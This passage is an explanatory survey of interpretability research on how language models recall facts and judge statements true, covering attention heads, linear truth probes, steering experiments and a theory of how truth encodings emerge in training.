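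The sum that works for recall would fail for judgment. In recall, each candidate answer has its own logit, so "Paris" can add a lot to the logit for "France" and little to the logit for "Peru". In a judgment, the candidate is part of the text, and the model has to answer "Yes" for some combinations of city and country and "No" for others. Adding one number for the city to one for the country cannot produce the right answer for every combination, as the four conditions at the end of the previous section showed. The model needs a step in which the effect of the country depends on the city. Attention can provide one, because an attention score multiplies a vector from one position by a vector from another.

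### From the topic to the answer

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, described recall more as a sequence of steps. They tested models ranging from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For the main experiment, they put 15 countries into 15 templates such as "As we all know, the capital of X is". They read GPT-2 small's intermediate vectors with the table that normally converts the last vector into logits, a method called the logit lens. The country's name became noticeable at layer 9 of the model's 12 layers (numbered 0 to 11), and the capital overtook it at layer 10.

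Two attention heads did most of the copying of the country to the final position. A feed-forward network then amplified or cancelled the outputs of individual heads, and one in a deep layer added a component that moved the vector from "France" towards "Paris", rather like a function get_capital(X) in a computer program. One of the two heads could also convert some countries to capitals by itself.

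Lv and colleagues also found that the last layer lowered the score of the correct answer in every model they tested. Its attention heads added frequent tokens, and its feed-forward network pushed the vector towards an average token. They interpret this as protection against overconfidence, because a confident wrong prediction increases the loss sharply. Lowering the correct answer's score makes sense in a model trained to predict varied text, but it would be surprising in a step meant to favour true answers.

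These early studies mostly identified single heads and layers in small models. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces a model's feed-forward networks with more interpretable components that imitate them, then graphs the steps the resulting model takes on a particular prompt. It demonstrates the method on an 18-layer model, and Lee and colleagues mention that later researchers used the same kind of replacement to trace multi-step recall. The graphs are much more detailed than the earlier findings, but they describe the replacement model, so their accuracy about the original depends on how closely the replacement imitates it. More recent work has also tested whether recalling a fact and judging a statement depend on the same components.

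### True and False heads in Vicuna

In *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025) looked for the components that Vicuna-33B, an open chat model based on Llama, uses to judge a statement. A typical problem begins "Tom has car. Lisa has piano. John has sweater." The model must then judge "The one who has car is Lisa?", and the correct answer is "No". Some problems also require general knowledge, such as that a dog is an animal or that Bangkok is in Thailand.

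Vicuna-33B has 3,120 attention heads. Ni and colleagues worked backwards from the logits of "Yes" and "No" and found four that seemed especially important, two True heads and two False heads, all in layers 14 and 15. On their account, these heads compare pairs. Earlier heads have collected the pair of Lisa and the piano at the word "Lisa", and the pair of Tom and the car at the word "car". The pairs do not match, so the False heads respond. If the question had named Tom, both positions would have held the pair of Tom and the car, and the True heads would have responded. The result passes to the end of the text, where a feed-forward network at layer 36 helps turn it into "Yes" or "No".

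The comparison uses queries and keys, so it is the kind of multiplicative step required to judge a statement. In 96 randomly chosen problems, the average activity of the True heads and of the False heads separated true statements from false ones well.

To test whether the heads affect the answer, Ni and colleagues imposed the expected attention pattern on the True heads and switched off the False heads when the answer should be "Yes", and did the reverse when it should be "No". Average accuracy on three tasks rose by 17% in the Vicuna model with 7 billion parameters, 14% in the 13-billion model and 6% in the 33-billion model. The gains are evidence that the heads influence the answer. But the researchers used the correct answers to decide which heads to strengthen, so the gains don't measure how much the models could improve without being given the answers.

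In a problem about Tom and his car, "true" means only that a statement agrees with the text. Ni and colleagues therefore also trained small classifiers on the activity of the four heads in Vicuna-33B and applied them to two other datasets. The classifiers scored 87% on a dataset in which one sentence either follows from another or contradicts it, and 86% on Marks and Tegmark's four sets of statements about the world. Vicuna-33B itself scored 97% and 90% when asked directly. So the four numbers that describe the heads' activity contain much of the information needed to judge a statement, although the classifiers had to learn from labelled examples how to combine them.

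The True heads also became active in the completion tasks, which required no judgment. Every prompt in these tasks began with a solved example, such as a full statement about who owns what. The True heads responded to that statement, and their output helped the model complete the next one in the same way. So a model can use heads involved in judging to complete a statement if the prompt contains a finished one to imitate. The main experiments on plain recall used prompts without solved examples, although Lv and colleagues found the same recall steps when they added them.

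### One circuit for many judgments

Judging whether a statement is true may be a special case of judgment in general. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) tests five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on five kinds of judgment: whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one sentence follows from another, how similar two sentences are, how good an answer is and how positive a review is. Each question appears in two formats, a rating from 1 to 5 and a choice between labels such as "Yes" and "No".

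The two formats sometimes led to different answers. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. To find the source of such disagreements, Feldhus and colleagues prepared pairs of prompts that should get opposite ratings and estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the difference. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference. They call the parts that both formats share the "latent evaluator" and the rest the "task formatters".

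Next, they traced the circuit for CREAK, a dataset of claims about people, places and things, which a model must label true or false. In Gemma-3-12B, this circuit included 71 to 92% of the components of an evaluator shared by the grammar, inference and similarity tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, it included 36 to 64%. These figures varied with the number of prompts and connections used, but a random set of the same size would have included about 5%. Checking a claim therefore involves many of the same components as judging grammar, particularly in Gemma.

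Taking part is a weaker condition than being necessary. Feldhus and colleagues set the evaluator's output to zero and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of heads and feed-forward networks at random. For the claims in CREAK, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Model | Intact | Without the evaluator | Without random components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5 | 84.0 | 48.0 |
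| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 | 47.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.0 | 81.0 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 82.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 |

Llama lost its ability to check claims when the researchers removed the evaluator, but it lost about as much when they removed random components. In the two models with measured overlap, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, accuracy barely fell without the evaluator. Other components may be able to take over its role, or it may have contributed little to these answers from the start. But in the original judging tasks, removing the evaluator's connections one after another eventually made the ratings collapse. The evidence for a common judging mechanism is therefore good for grammar or similarity and much weaker for truth.

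Feldhus and colleagues also compared choosing an answer with recalling one. When they removed only the evaluator's three attention heads from Gemma-3-12B, its scores on three sets of multiple-choice questions fell by 14 to 18 percentage points. Its accuracy at completing sentences like "The capital of X is" barely changed, going from 60.3% to 60.0%. So these heads matter for choosing between answers given in the prompt, but not for recall. This is close to the contrast between the two questions about Paris but doesn't fully match it, because accuracy on true-or-false claims fell by only 2.5 points.

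Recall and judgment are not fully separate in Gemma either. Removing the whole evaluator, including its feed-forward networks, lowered recall to 49.7%, compared with about 63% after removing random components. Gemma-3-27B showed a similar drop. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that recall does not depend on the evaluator in the Qwen and Llama models, but the results from their smallest models give little support for this. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the evaluator lowered recall from 44.7% to 4.7%, and removing random components lowered it to 3.4%. Because random removals of the same size hurt recall about as much, this result doesn't show whether recall depends on the evaluator.

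The components that a study identifies depend partly on its method, and so does any percentage of shared components it reports. Feldhus and colleagues compared their circuits with those from an older method that tests connections one at a time, using a small sample of ten prompt pairs. The two sets of circuits shared only 2 to 3% of their connections and 16 to 31% of their components, though this agreement was better than chance.

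The answer a model gives can also differ from its internal evaluation. Feldhus and colleagues copied the evaluator's activations from a prompt that led to a top rating into a yes-or-no prompt that would have led to "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answer to "Yes" in at least 99% of cases on three of the five tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, it worked in 97% of cases for similarity but in fewer than 1% for inference, where the model has to choose between three labels. They attribute the failures mainly to the formatters. If they are right, a model could wrongly answer "False" because of the last steps before the output, even when its earlier evaluation was correct.

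### Checking a sum against a target

Models that write out their reasoning often judge their own statements as they go. Lee and colleagues studied this in a version of Qwen2.5-3B that they had trained by reinforcement learning on a number puzzle called CountDown. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, for instance, the model tries combinations until it reaches 40 × 14 / 20. Training had made the model follow each attempt with either "this works" or "not 28" in brackets, so the researchers could examine the activations just before each verdict.

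A linear probe distinguished correct from incorrect attempts with over 90% accuracy in most layers. Adding the probe's direction to the activations could make the model label a failed attempt correct, or the reverse. Lee and colleagues then looked for the source of this judgment and found that 33 of the model's 576 attention heads directed at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt when an attempt was correct. Switching off all 33 made the model reject correct solutions and keep searching. Switching off just three of them, all in layer 17, had the same effect.

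The logit lens gave some indication of how the model represents the verdict. In the last few layers, it showed tokens such as "SUCCESS", "yes" and "bingo" for correct attempts, and Chinese expressions for "does not conform" and "incompatible" for incorrect ones. The model's output contained only "this works" or "not 28", so a model can hold something like the concept of success without writing the word. However, the lens only shows the tokens whose vectors lie nearest to the activation. When the researchers switched off the feed-forward values most closely associated with success, the probability of "this" fell, but it remained the most likely token.

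The three heads are only part of the mechanism. In the original Qwen model, before the puzzle training, switching off the 33 heads had a similar effect, but the three were less decisive. In a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, the researchers had to switch off 351 heads, and the model often recovered. It first rejected a correct solution, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it.

Checking is also unusually easy in CountDown, because the target is in the prompt and the model only has to compare two numbers. The question about Paris doesn't independently state where Paris is, so the model has to recall it. Lee and colleagues call the first kind of checking context-based verification and the second kind prior-based verification. They suspect that both lead to similar internal states, but they tested only the first.

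### Why bananas are yellow

The most direct claim that a model recalls a fact and confirms it by different means comes from Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, who spoke to MIT Technology Review about Claude, the company's commercial model. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports his remarks that Anthropic found Claude uses one mechanism to recall that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected mechanism to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Batson compared a model that contradicts itself to a book with praise for pizza on one page and for pasta on another, where it would make little sense to ask what the book really thinks.

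This is weak public evidence for an important claim, because The Decoder gives no model version, method or data. "Not connected" could mean that the two mechanisms have no components in common, or that they share some components but neither uses the other's result. The second reading fits the open models better, since removing Gemma's evaluator damaged the model's recall, while removing three heads damaged only multiple-choice answers. But Claude could differ from those models in this respect.

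Checking the claim would require tracing how information moves between positions when Claude judges a statement. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, including Batson, 2025) describes a suitable method. It explains why a head attends from one position to another by showing which properties at the two positions interact, and adds this information to graphs of the kind used in *Circuit Tracing*. Researchers could make such a graph for each task and see whether the answer "yellow" plays any part in producing the answer "true".

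If the two mechanisms work independently, a model could complete "Bananas are" with "yellow" and still deny that bananas are yellow, without any intention to deceive. It would also matter which mechanism an experiment measures. Researchers have trained most truth probes on statements with no question attached, such as "The city of Paris is in France". The model is not asked to recall a fact or to judge whether the statement is true, and asking it for a judgment can change a probe's results.

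## How true and false statements separate inside the model

To look for a truth direction, researchers take statements labelled true or false, run each one through the model, and save the activation at its last token, usually the full stop, at a chosen layer. Each activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear probe consists of a direction θ in that space and a rule that classifies a statement as true or false by its point's position along θ.

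### Two ways to choose a direction

The standard method, logistic regression, gives an activation x a probability of being true:

> p(x) = σ(θ·x + b),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and turns 0 into 0.5. If yᵢ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, the fitting procedure adjusts θ and b to minimize

> −Σᵢ [yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ))]

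This is the same kind of penalty as the next-token loss, with the labels "true" and "false" in place of tokens.

Marks and Tegmark proposed a simpler alternative, mass-mean probing. It takes the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and subtracts the average of the false ones, μ⁻:

> θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,  p(x) = σ(θ·x)

There is no constant b because the method first centres the data by subtracting the overall average from every activation.

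The two methods can give different directions even when truth has a clear direction of its own. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. A true statement about a city adds 3 to the first number, and a false one subtracts 3 from it. A famous city also adds 4 to both numbers, and an obscure one subtracts 4 from both. The activations for two ordinary cities differ slightly at random.

| City | True statement | False statement |
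|---|---|---|
| Famous | (7, 4) | (1, 4) |
| Obscure | (−1, −4) | (−7, −4) |
| Ordinary | (4, −1) | (−2, −1) |
| Ordinary | (2, 1) | (−4, 1) |

The true statements average (3, 0) and the false ones (−3, 0), so the mass-mean direction is (6, 0). It classifies six of the eight statements correctly, but it gives the true statement about the obscure city a score of −6 and the false one about the famous city a score of +6. Logistic regression finds the direction (5, −3), which classifies all eight correctly. This direction is 8 times the truth direction (1, 0) minus 3 times the fame direction (1, 1), so adding it to an activation would make the statement look truer and the city look more obscure. The mass-mean direction classifies less accurately here, but it runs exactly along the truth direction.

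A mass-mean probe can make a similar correction without giving up its direction. It uses Σ, the covariance matrix, which records how the points scatter around the average of their own class:

> p(x) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x)

In the example, Σ⁻¹θ is about (3.2, −2.8), which also classifies all eight statements correctly. Marks and Tegmark apply this correction only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, because the scatter may differ in other datasets.

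A probe's accuracy on its own training statements means very little, because in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred points, including a random one. High accuracy on new statements shows that a single weighted sum of the activations can distinguish the true statements from the false ones. But the probe might be detecting a property other than truth, such as a difference in wording, and later layers might not use that information.

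### The first classifiers

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave a reason to expect a model to hold information about whether a statement is true. A text that contains "The sun orbits the Earth" may go on to call this an old misconception, while one that contains "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to other planets. Tracking whether earlier statements were true would therefore help a model predict the next token.

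A model chooses one token at a time, so it can write a false statement and still represent it as false afterwards. "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" gives the example of a model that writes that the town of Tiztoutine is "located in the republic of". The town is in Morocco, which is not a republic, so no country name can correctly complete the sentence, and the model writes "Niger".

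Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. With activations from the best layer, it averaged 71% accuracy for OPT-6.7b, an open model from Meta, and 83% for the smallest LLaMA-2. The same classifier scored 54% on vectors from BERT, an older language model. Prompting OPT to judge the statements itself, with a few solved examples, also gave 54%.

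Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment and got almost identical averages, but they questioned the statements it used. A model would hardly ever write something as odd as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", so a classifier might respond to the oddity. The method also did worse on 245 statements that OPT had written and people had checked. In the repetition, its accuracy on these statements was at most 64%, or 73% after Servedio and colleagues adjusted the cut-off between true and false. Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that these classifiers fail on statements with "not".

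### Simpler statements and larger models

Marks and Tegmark wanted statements so simple that a model's ignorance would not affect the results. Besides statements about cities, they used statements about the meanings of Spanish words (such as the false "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'") and comparisons of numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. They also included negated versions of the city and translation statements, and pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or".

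They also removed some easy clues. If most statements ending in "China" were true, a probe could succeed on them just by detecting "China", so they drew the countries in false statements in the same proportions as those in true ones. They made each half of an "and" statement true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, independently of the other, so that the whole statement is true half the time. For harder tests, they borrowed three less tidy datasets, including CounterFact, a large collection of facts about people, places and things, each with a false variant.

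To find out where in the network to look, they used patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. One run ended with the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a request to label it true or false. The other run had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which made the statement true. They copied activations one at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far each one moved the answer towards "TRUE".

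Activations in three places had a large effect. The first was the city's name, the second was the end of the statement and its full stop, and the third was the end of the prompt, where the vector already favoured tokens like "true". At the full stop, the model has processed the whole statement but not yet the request to judge it, so Marks and Tegmark took their activations there, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the full stop had this role for cities but not for Spanish translations.

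They then plotted the activations along the directions of greatest variation, this time using text that didn't ask whether the statement was true. In the two larger models, true and false statements formed separate regions, even though the directions had been chosen without using the labels. These datasets were built so that little besides truth varied, so the result doesn't show that truth is among the most prominent things in a model's activations generally. The separation was absent in the earliest layers and appeared rather suddenly a few layers later. It appeared later still for the two-part statements, as expected if the model has to process each half first.

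### From numbers to Spanish words

A direction that separates true from false statements about cities might be specific to that subject. Marks and Tegmark tested this by training probes on one subject and applying them to another. In both larger models, probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified statements about Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy, regardless of probing method. Probes generally transferred better in larger models. Mass-mean probes did about as well as logistic regression in the two larger models but worse in the smallest.

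Such a probe might be detecting how probable a statement is rather than whether it is true. For plain statements about cities and translations, the probability the 70-billion-parameter model gave a statement correlated strongly with its truth (0.85 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). Negating the statements reversed the correlations, to −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model still gives "France" a higher probability than other countries.

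Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that made no factual claim and ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. These probes worked on statements about translations that weren't negated, but did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements were less probable than false ones. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations scored 96% and 99% on negated statements about translations in the two larger models, so probability alone cannot explain why probes trained on one topic work on another.

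### How much the wording gives away

Another possibility is that the probes just read the words. An activation carries plenty of information about a sentence's wording, so a probe could succeed without using anything the model had worked out or learned about the world. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this with classifiers that had no access to a language model. They received only counts of short sequences of letters and words, and trained on the same statements as the probes. Their accuracy is the floor, which a probe has to beat before its score says anything about the model. The ceiling is the best possible score, here 1. The useful quantity is the share of the distance between them that the probe covers:

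> U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Within a single dataset, the floor was close to chance (0.5) for most subjects, including cities (0.46) and CounterFact (0.53). But it was 0.99 for "larger than" and 0.97 for "smaller than", so a probe trained and tested on number comparisons shows almost nothing about the model.

A classifier that only adds up a number for each word can correctly judge statements of the form "x is larger than y", because x − y is positive exactly when the statement is true. This method fails for statements that place a city in a country, because adding one number for the city to one for the country cannot pick out the true statements.

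What it learns about number words is no help with Spanish, though. Garg trained the word-based classifiers on one set of statements, tested them on another, and compared them with the published mass-mean probes for the two larger LLaMA-2 models:

| Training statements | Test statements | Word-based floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
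| Cities and their negations | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first row, the floor is at chance and the probes close 94% of the gap between it and a perfect score. This is strong evidence that they pick up something the model adds to the words. At least one published probe fails Garg's test. Other researchers had read a user's age from a chat version of LLaMA-2 with an accuracy of 0.98, but the word-based classifier was just as accurate.

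The results in the last two rows are much weaker. A floor of zero means that the word-based classifier got every statement wrong. A statement that begins with "ninety-eight" is probably true if it continues "is larger than" and probably false if it continues "is smaller than", so the patterns the classifier had learned from one kind of comparison were backwards for the other. The probe for the 13-billion model was wrong almost as consistently, as expected, since Marks and Tegmark found opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison in that model. Their plots showed a shared direction in the 70-billion model, but the probe still scored only 0.55 there, barely above chance.

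The result for negated cities is odder because the larger model did worse, scoring 0.37, which is close to the floor. Training on both forms of a statement avoided the problem in the first two rows.

The floor depends on the classifiers that Garg chose, and a better text classifier might raise it. These classifiers also can't interpret Spanish, so they would score at chance on the translations whether the probes detect truth or something closely related, such as what most people believe.

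### Moving statements across the boundary

If the model uses the direction, changing an activation along it should change the model's answer. Marks and Tegmark gave the two larger models a statement translating a Spanish word, after two correctly labelled examples, and asked for "TRUE" or "FALSE". They added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones. They scaled the direction so that, as measured by the probe, adding it would move the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones.

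They scored the effect on the difference between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". Suppose that this difference averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones. If the change raises the false ones to 0.4, it has closed 0.8 of a gap of 1.0, and the score is 0.8. A score above 1 means that the change overshot. The full results for the two methods were:

| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
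|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
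| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction found in statements about cities or numbers can change how a model judges a Spanish translation, even though none of the training statements were about Spanish words. In the 13-billion model, the mass-mean directions were far more effective than the logistic ones. This fits the example with famous cities, since a direction that also corrects for something else is poorly suited to changing truth alone. In the 70-billion model, the methods differed much less. Every direction found from true and false statements almost completely switched the model's judgment from true to false, but only partly switched it from false to true.

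The bottom row complicates the view that these effects come from a truth direction. The mass-mean direction for likely text had nothing to do with facts and was unreliable at classifying them, but it closed 70% of the gap from false to true in the 13-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because true translations are also much more probable than false ones, but they list the result among their open questions. It is also unclear why adding the "smaller than" number comparisons to the training data made probes better at classifying the translations but made the probes' directions less effective in the 13-billion-parameter model.

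### An axis from pairs of sentences

All of this concerns one family of models from 2023. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, examined fourteen open models from six families, all with fewer than four billion parameters. The method starts with pairs of sentences that differ in a single content word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Subtracting one activation from the other removes most of what the sentences share. If dᵢ is the difference for pair i, the axis is the direction v of length 1 that maximizes

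> Σᵢ (v·dᵢ)²

Swapping the labels within a pair turns dᵢ into −dᵢ, which has the same square. The method therefore finds the axis without labels showing which sentence in a pair is true, although whoever wrote the pairs had to know the facts. It needs labels only once, to decide which end of the axis stands for "true".

The full stop gives both sentences the same last token, so their vectors at that position are identical before the first layer. Any later difference must have come from earlier in the sentence. When Vicidomini left out the full stop, the last token was the answer itself, so the axis partly reflected the difference between the two answer words, and the signal looked simpler than it was.

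Vicidomini measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, the results on new pairs were:

| Statements | Axis | Logistic probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 |
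| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The model could complete the common facts, but it answered only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts correctly. True and false CounterFact statements were also harder to tell apart, so the truth signal seems to be weaker where the model is less accurate. Vicidomini also concludes from the gap between the two columns that a single direction captures most of the truth signal for facts the model can complete correctly, while the signal for other facts spreads over many dimensions.

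The evidence for this second claim is thin. The gap grew only from 0.051 to 0.062 between the first two rows, and a single score on 250 pairs has a sampling error of about 0.022. Vicidomini also reports that the gap narrows within each family as the models' knowledge increases. It fell from 0.141 to 0.118 for the two Llama models, but in the Gemma and Granite families, the model that answered more prompts correctly had the larger gap. A gap of this kind also doesn't show how many dimensions truth has, because a logistic probe reads along a single direction too. In the example with famous cities, logistic regression beat the mass-mean direction although truth had only one dimension.

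The jump to 0.203 in the last row is much larger and has a better explanation. Different kinds of facts have somewhat different truth directions, so a direction fitted to a mixture of facts is a compromise between them. Vicidomini fitted a separate direction for each of 33 relations in CounterFact, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer, and measured the angles between them. The pattern of angles was similar across separately trained models. All 91 comparisons between two models gave a positive correlation, with an average of 0.80 after a correction for measurement noise. In an early layer, the correlation was close to zero.

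### Which components strengthen the signal

Attention and the feed-forward network each add their own vector to the residual stream, so Vicidomini looked for the truth signal in each contribution separately. At the layer where the signal was clearest, attention's contribution separated true from false better than the feed-forward network's in all fourteen models. In Llama-3.2-3B, attention scored 0.887, the feed-forward network 0.814, and the whole residual stream 0.787. This result follows partly from the design. The two sentences have the same token at the full stop, and only attention can bring in information from other positions, which the feed-forward network can then only transform.

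After that layer, the feed-forward network usually pushed true statements towards the false side, measured along an axis fitted just before it acted, while attention usually pushed them further towards the true side. The main exception was a Granite mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks.

To measure the effect, Vicidomini switched off one component or the other in the next three layers and fitted a new axis at the end of them:

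| Model | Before the three layers | No attention | Nothing switched off | No feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.831 | 0.738 | 0.793 | 0.846 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.785 | 0.593 | 0.740 | 0.847 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.748 | 0.536 | 0.574 | 0.785 |

The signal normally faded over these layers, but it became slightly clearer without the feed-forward networks. The same was true of the other six models in this test.

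Feed-forward networks can't explain most of the fading, however. In a test on six models, Vicidomini removed only the part of their output that lay along the truth axis. This helped in 17 of 18 cases, while removing a random direction made no difference, but the average gain was only 0.014. At the layer just after the peak, removing everything except the part along the axis weakened the signal in later layers in three of the models. Later layers evidently turn some of the removed material back into a difference between true and false statements, so the direction that separates them keeps changing as the vector passes through the network.

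## How training can produce a truth signal

An untrained network has no truth signal. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and fitted four kinds of probe to its activations for statements about classes of animals. On new statements, the probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, close to chance. With the trained weights, all four reached 1.0. So training creates the difference, even though the next-token loss has no term for truth and nobody labels the training text as true or false.

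Azaria and Mitchell suggested that tracking whether earlier statements were true would help a model predict what comes next. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) stated this idea as a hypothesis precise enough to calculate with, then built a transformer small enough to show how a truth signal could arise.

### True statements occur together

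The truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore give "flat" a higher probability.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. They kept the 71,274 event mentions marked as certain, of which 2.09% were "certain-false". If such mentions were scattered at random, about 0.044% of pairs from the same article (0.0209²) would both be certain-false. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

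The clustering is indirect evidence for the hypothesis because these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened or not happened. For example, an accurate report that a company did not sell a factory contains an event labeled certain-false but no false statement. Denials may well cluster for reasons unrelated to unreliable authors.

### The value of one hidden bit

In their experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues replaced natural text with sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. Each subject has exactly one correct attribute. A hidden variable T determines whether a sequence is true, which happens with probability ρ. In a true sequence, both attributes are correct, as in "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". In a false one, both are drawn at random from the list of all attributes, which might give "France, Madrid, Italy, Oslo".

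The model never receives T, but it can infer T from the text. If it has memorized that Paris goes with France, then "France, Madrid" is enough to identify the sequence as false, so the last token could be anything.

How much is this worth in terms of the loss? Suppose that there are A attributes, where A is large, and that the model has memorized all the correct pairs. If it ignores T, its best policy is to give the correct last token a probability of about ρ and to spread the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over all the attributes. If it uses T, it gives the correct token a probability of 1 in true sequences and gives every attribute 1/A in false ones. With logarithms to base 2, the loss on the last token is:

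| | Ignoring T | Using T | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sequence | −log ρ | 0 | −log ρ |
| False sequence | log A − log(1 − ρ) | log A | −log(1 − ρ) |

True sequences make up a share ρ of the data, so the average saving is

> H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ, the standard measure of how uncertain a yes-or-no variable is. If half of the sequences are true, H(0.5) is 1 bit. If 99% are true, the saving is 0.0145 bits on each true sequence and 6.64 bits on each false one, an average of about 0.08 bits. Most of that comes from the rare false sequences, where a model that ignores T makes confident but wrong predictions. At 99.9%, the incentive is only about 0.011 bits, but it never disappears as long as some sequences are false.

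### How a match cancels out

Ravfogel and colleagues first explained how a network could track truth in a simple case, a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward network. Attention in this model averages over the positions so far, and all the token and position vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Training adjusts only the value matrix W, which determines what each token contributes to the average.

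Write e(France) for the vector with which "France" enters the model, and u(Paris) for the output vector that determines the score of "Paris" as the next token. After training, the value matrix acts on a subject and on an attribute roughly as follows:

> W e(France) = −e(France) + u(Paris)
>
> W e(Madrid) = e(Spain) − u(Madrid)

The subject adds the attribute that the model recalls for it, by the kind of key-value lookup that factual recall relies on, and subtracts itself. The attribute does the reverse: it adds the subject it belongs to and subtracts itself. In a trained model each of the four terms has its own positive coefficient, but here they are all set to 1. At any position that attends to both tokens, the contributions add up:

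> France, Paris: −e(France) + u(Paris) + e(France) − u(Paris) = 0
>
> France, Madrid: −e(France) + u(Paris) + e(Spain) − u(Madrid)

When the recalled and observed attributes match, all the terms cancel and the squared norm (squared length) is 0. When they don't match, four vectors at right angles remain, and the squared norm is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. The squared norm can still distinguish true pairs from false ones when the cancellation is imperfect. If the coefficients are α₁ and α₂ for the subject terms and β₁ and β₂ for the attribute terms, the squared norm of a false pair exceeds that of a true pair by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂, which is positive whenever all four coefficients are positive.

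A linear probe cannot yet detect a difference in length, because the sum still consists of one term for the subject and one for the attribute. That same structure ruled out a truth direction in a pure record of words and roles. Ravfogel and colleagues use the same argument to prove that no linear separator exists at this stage.

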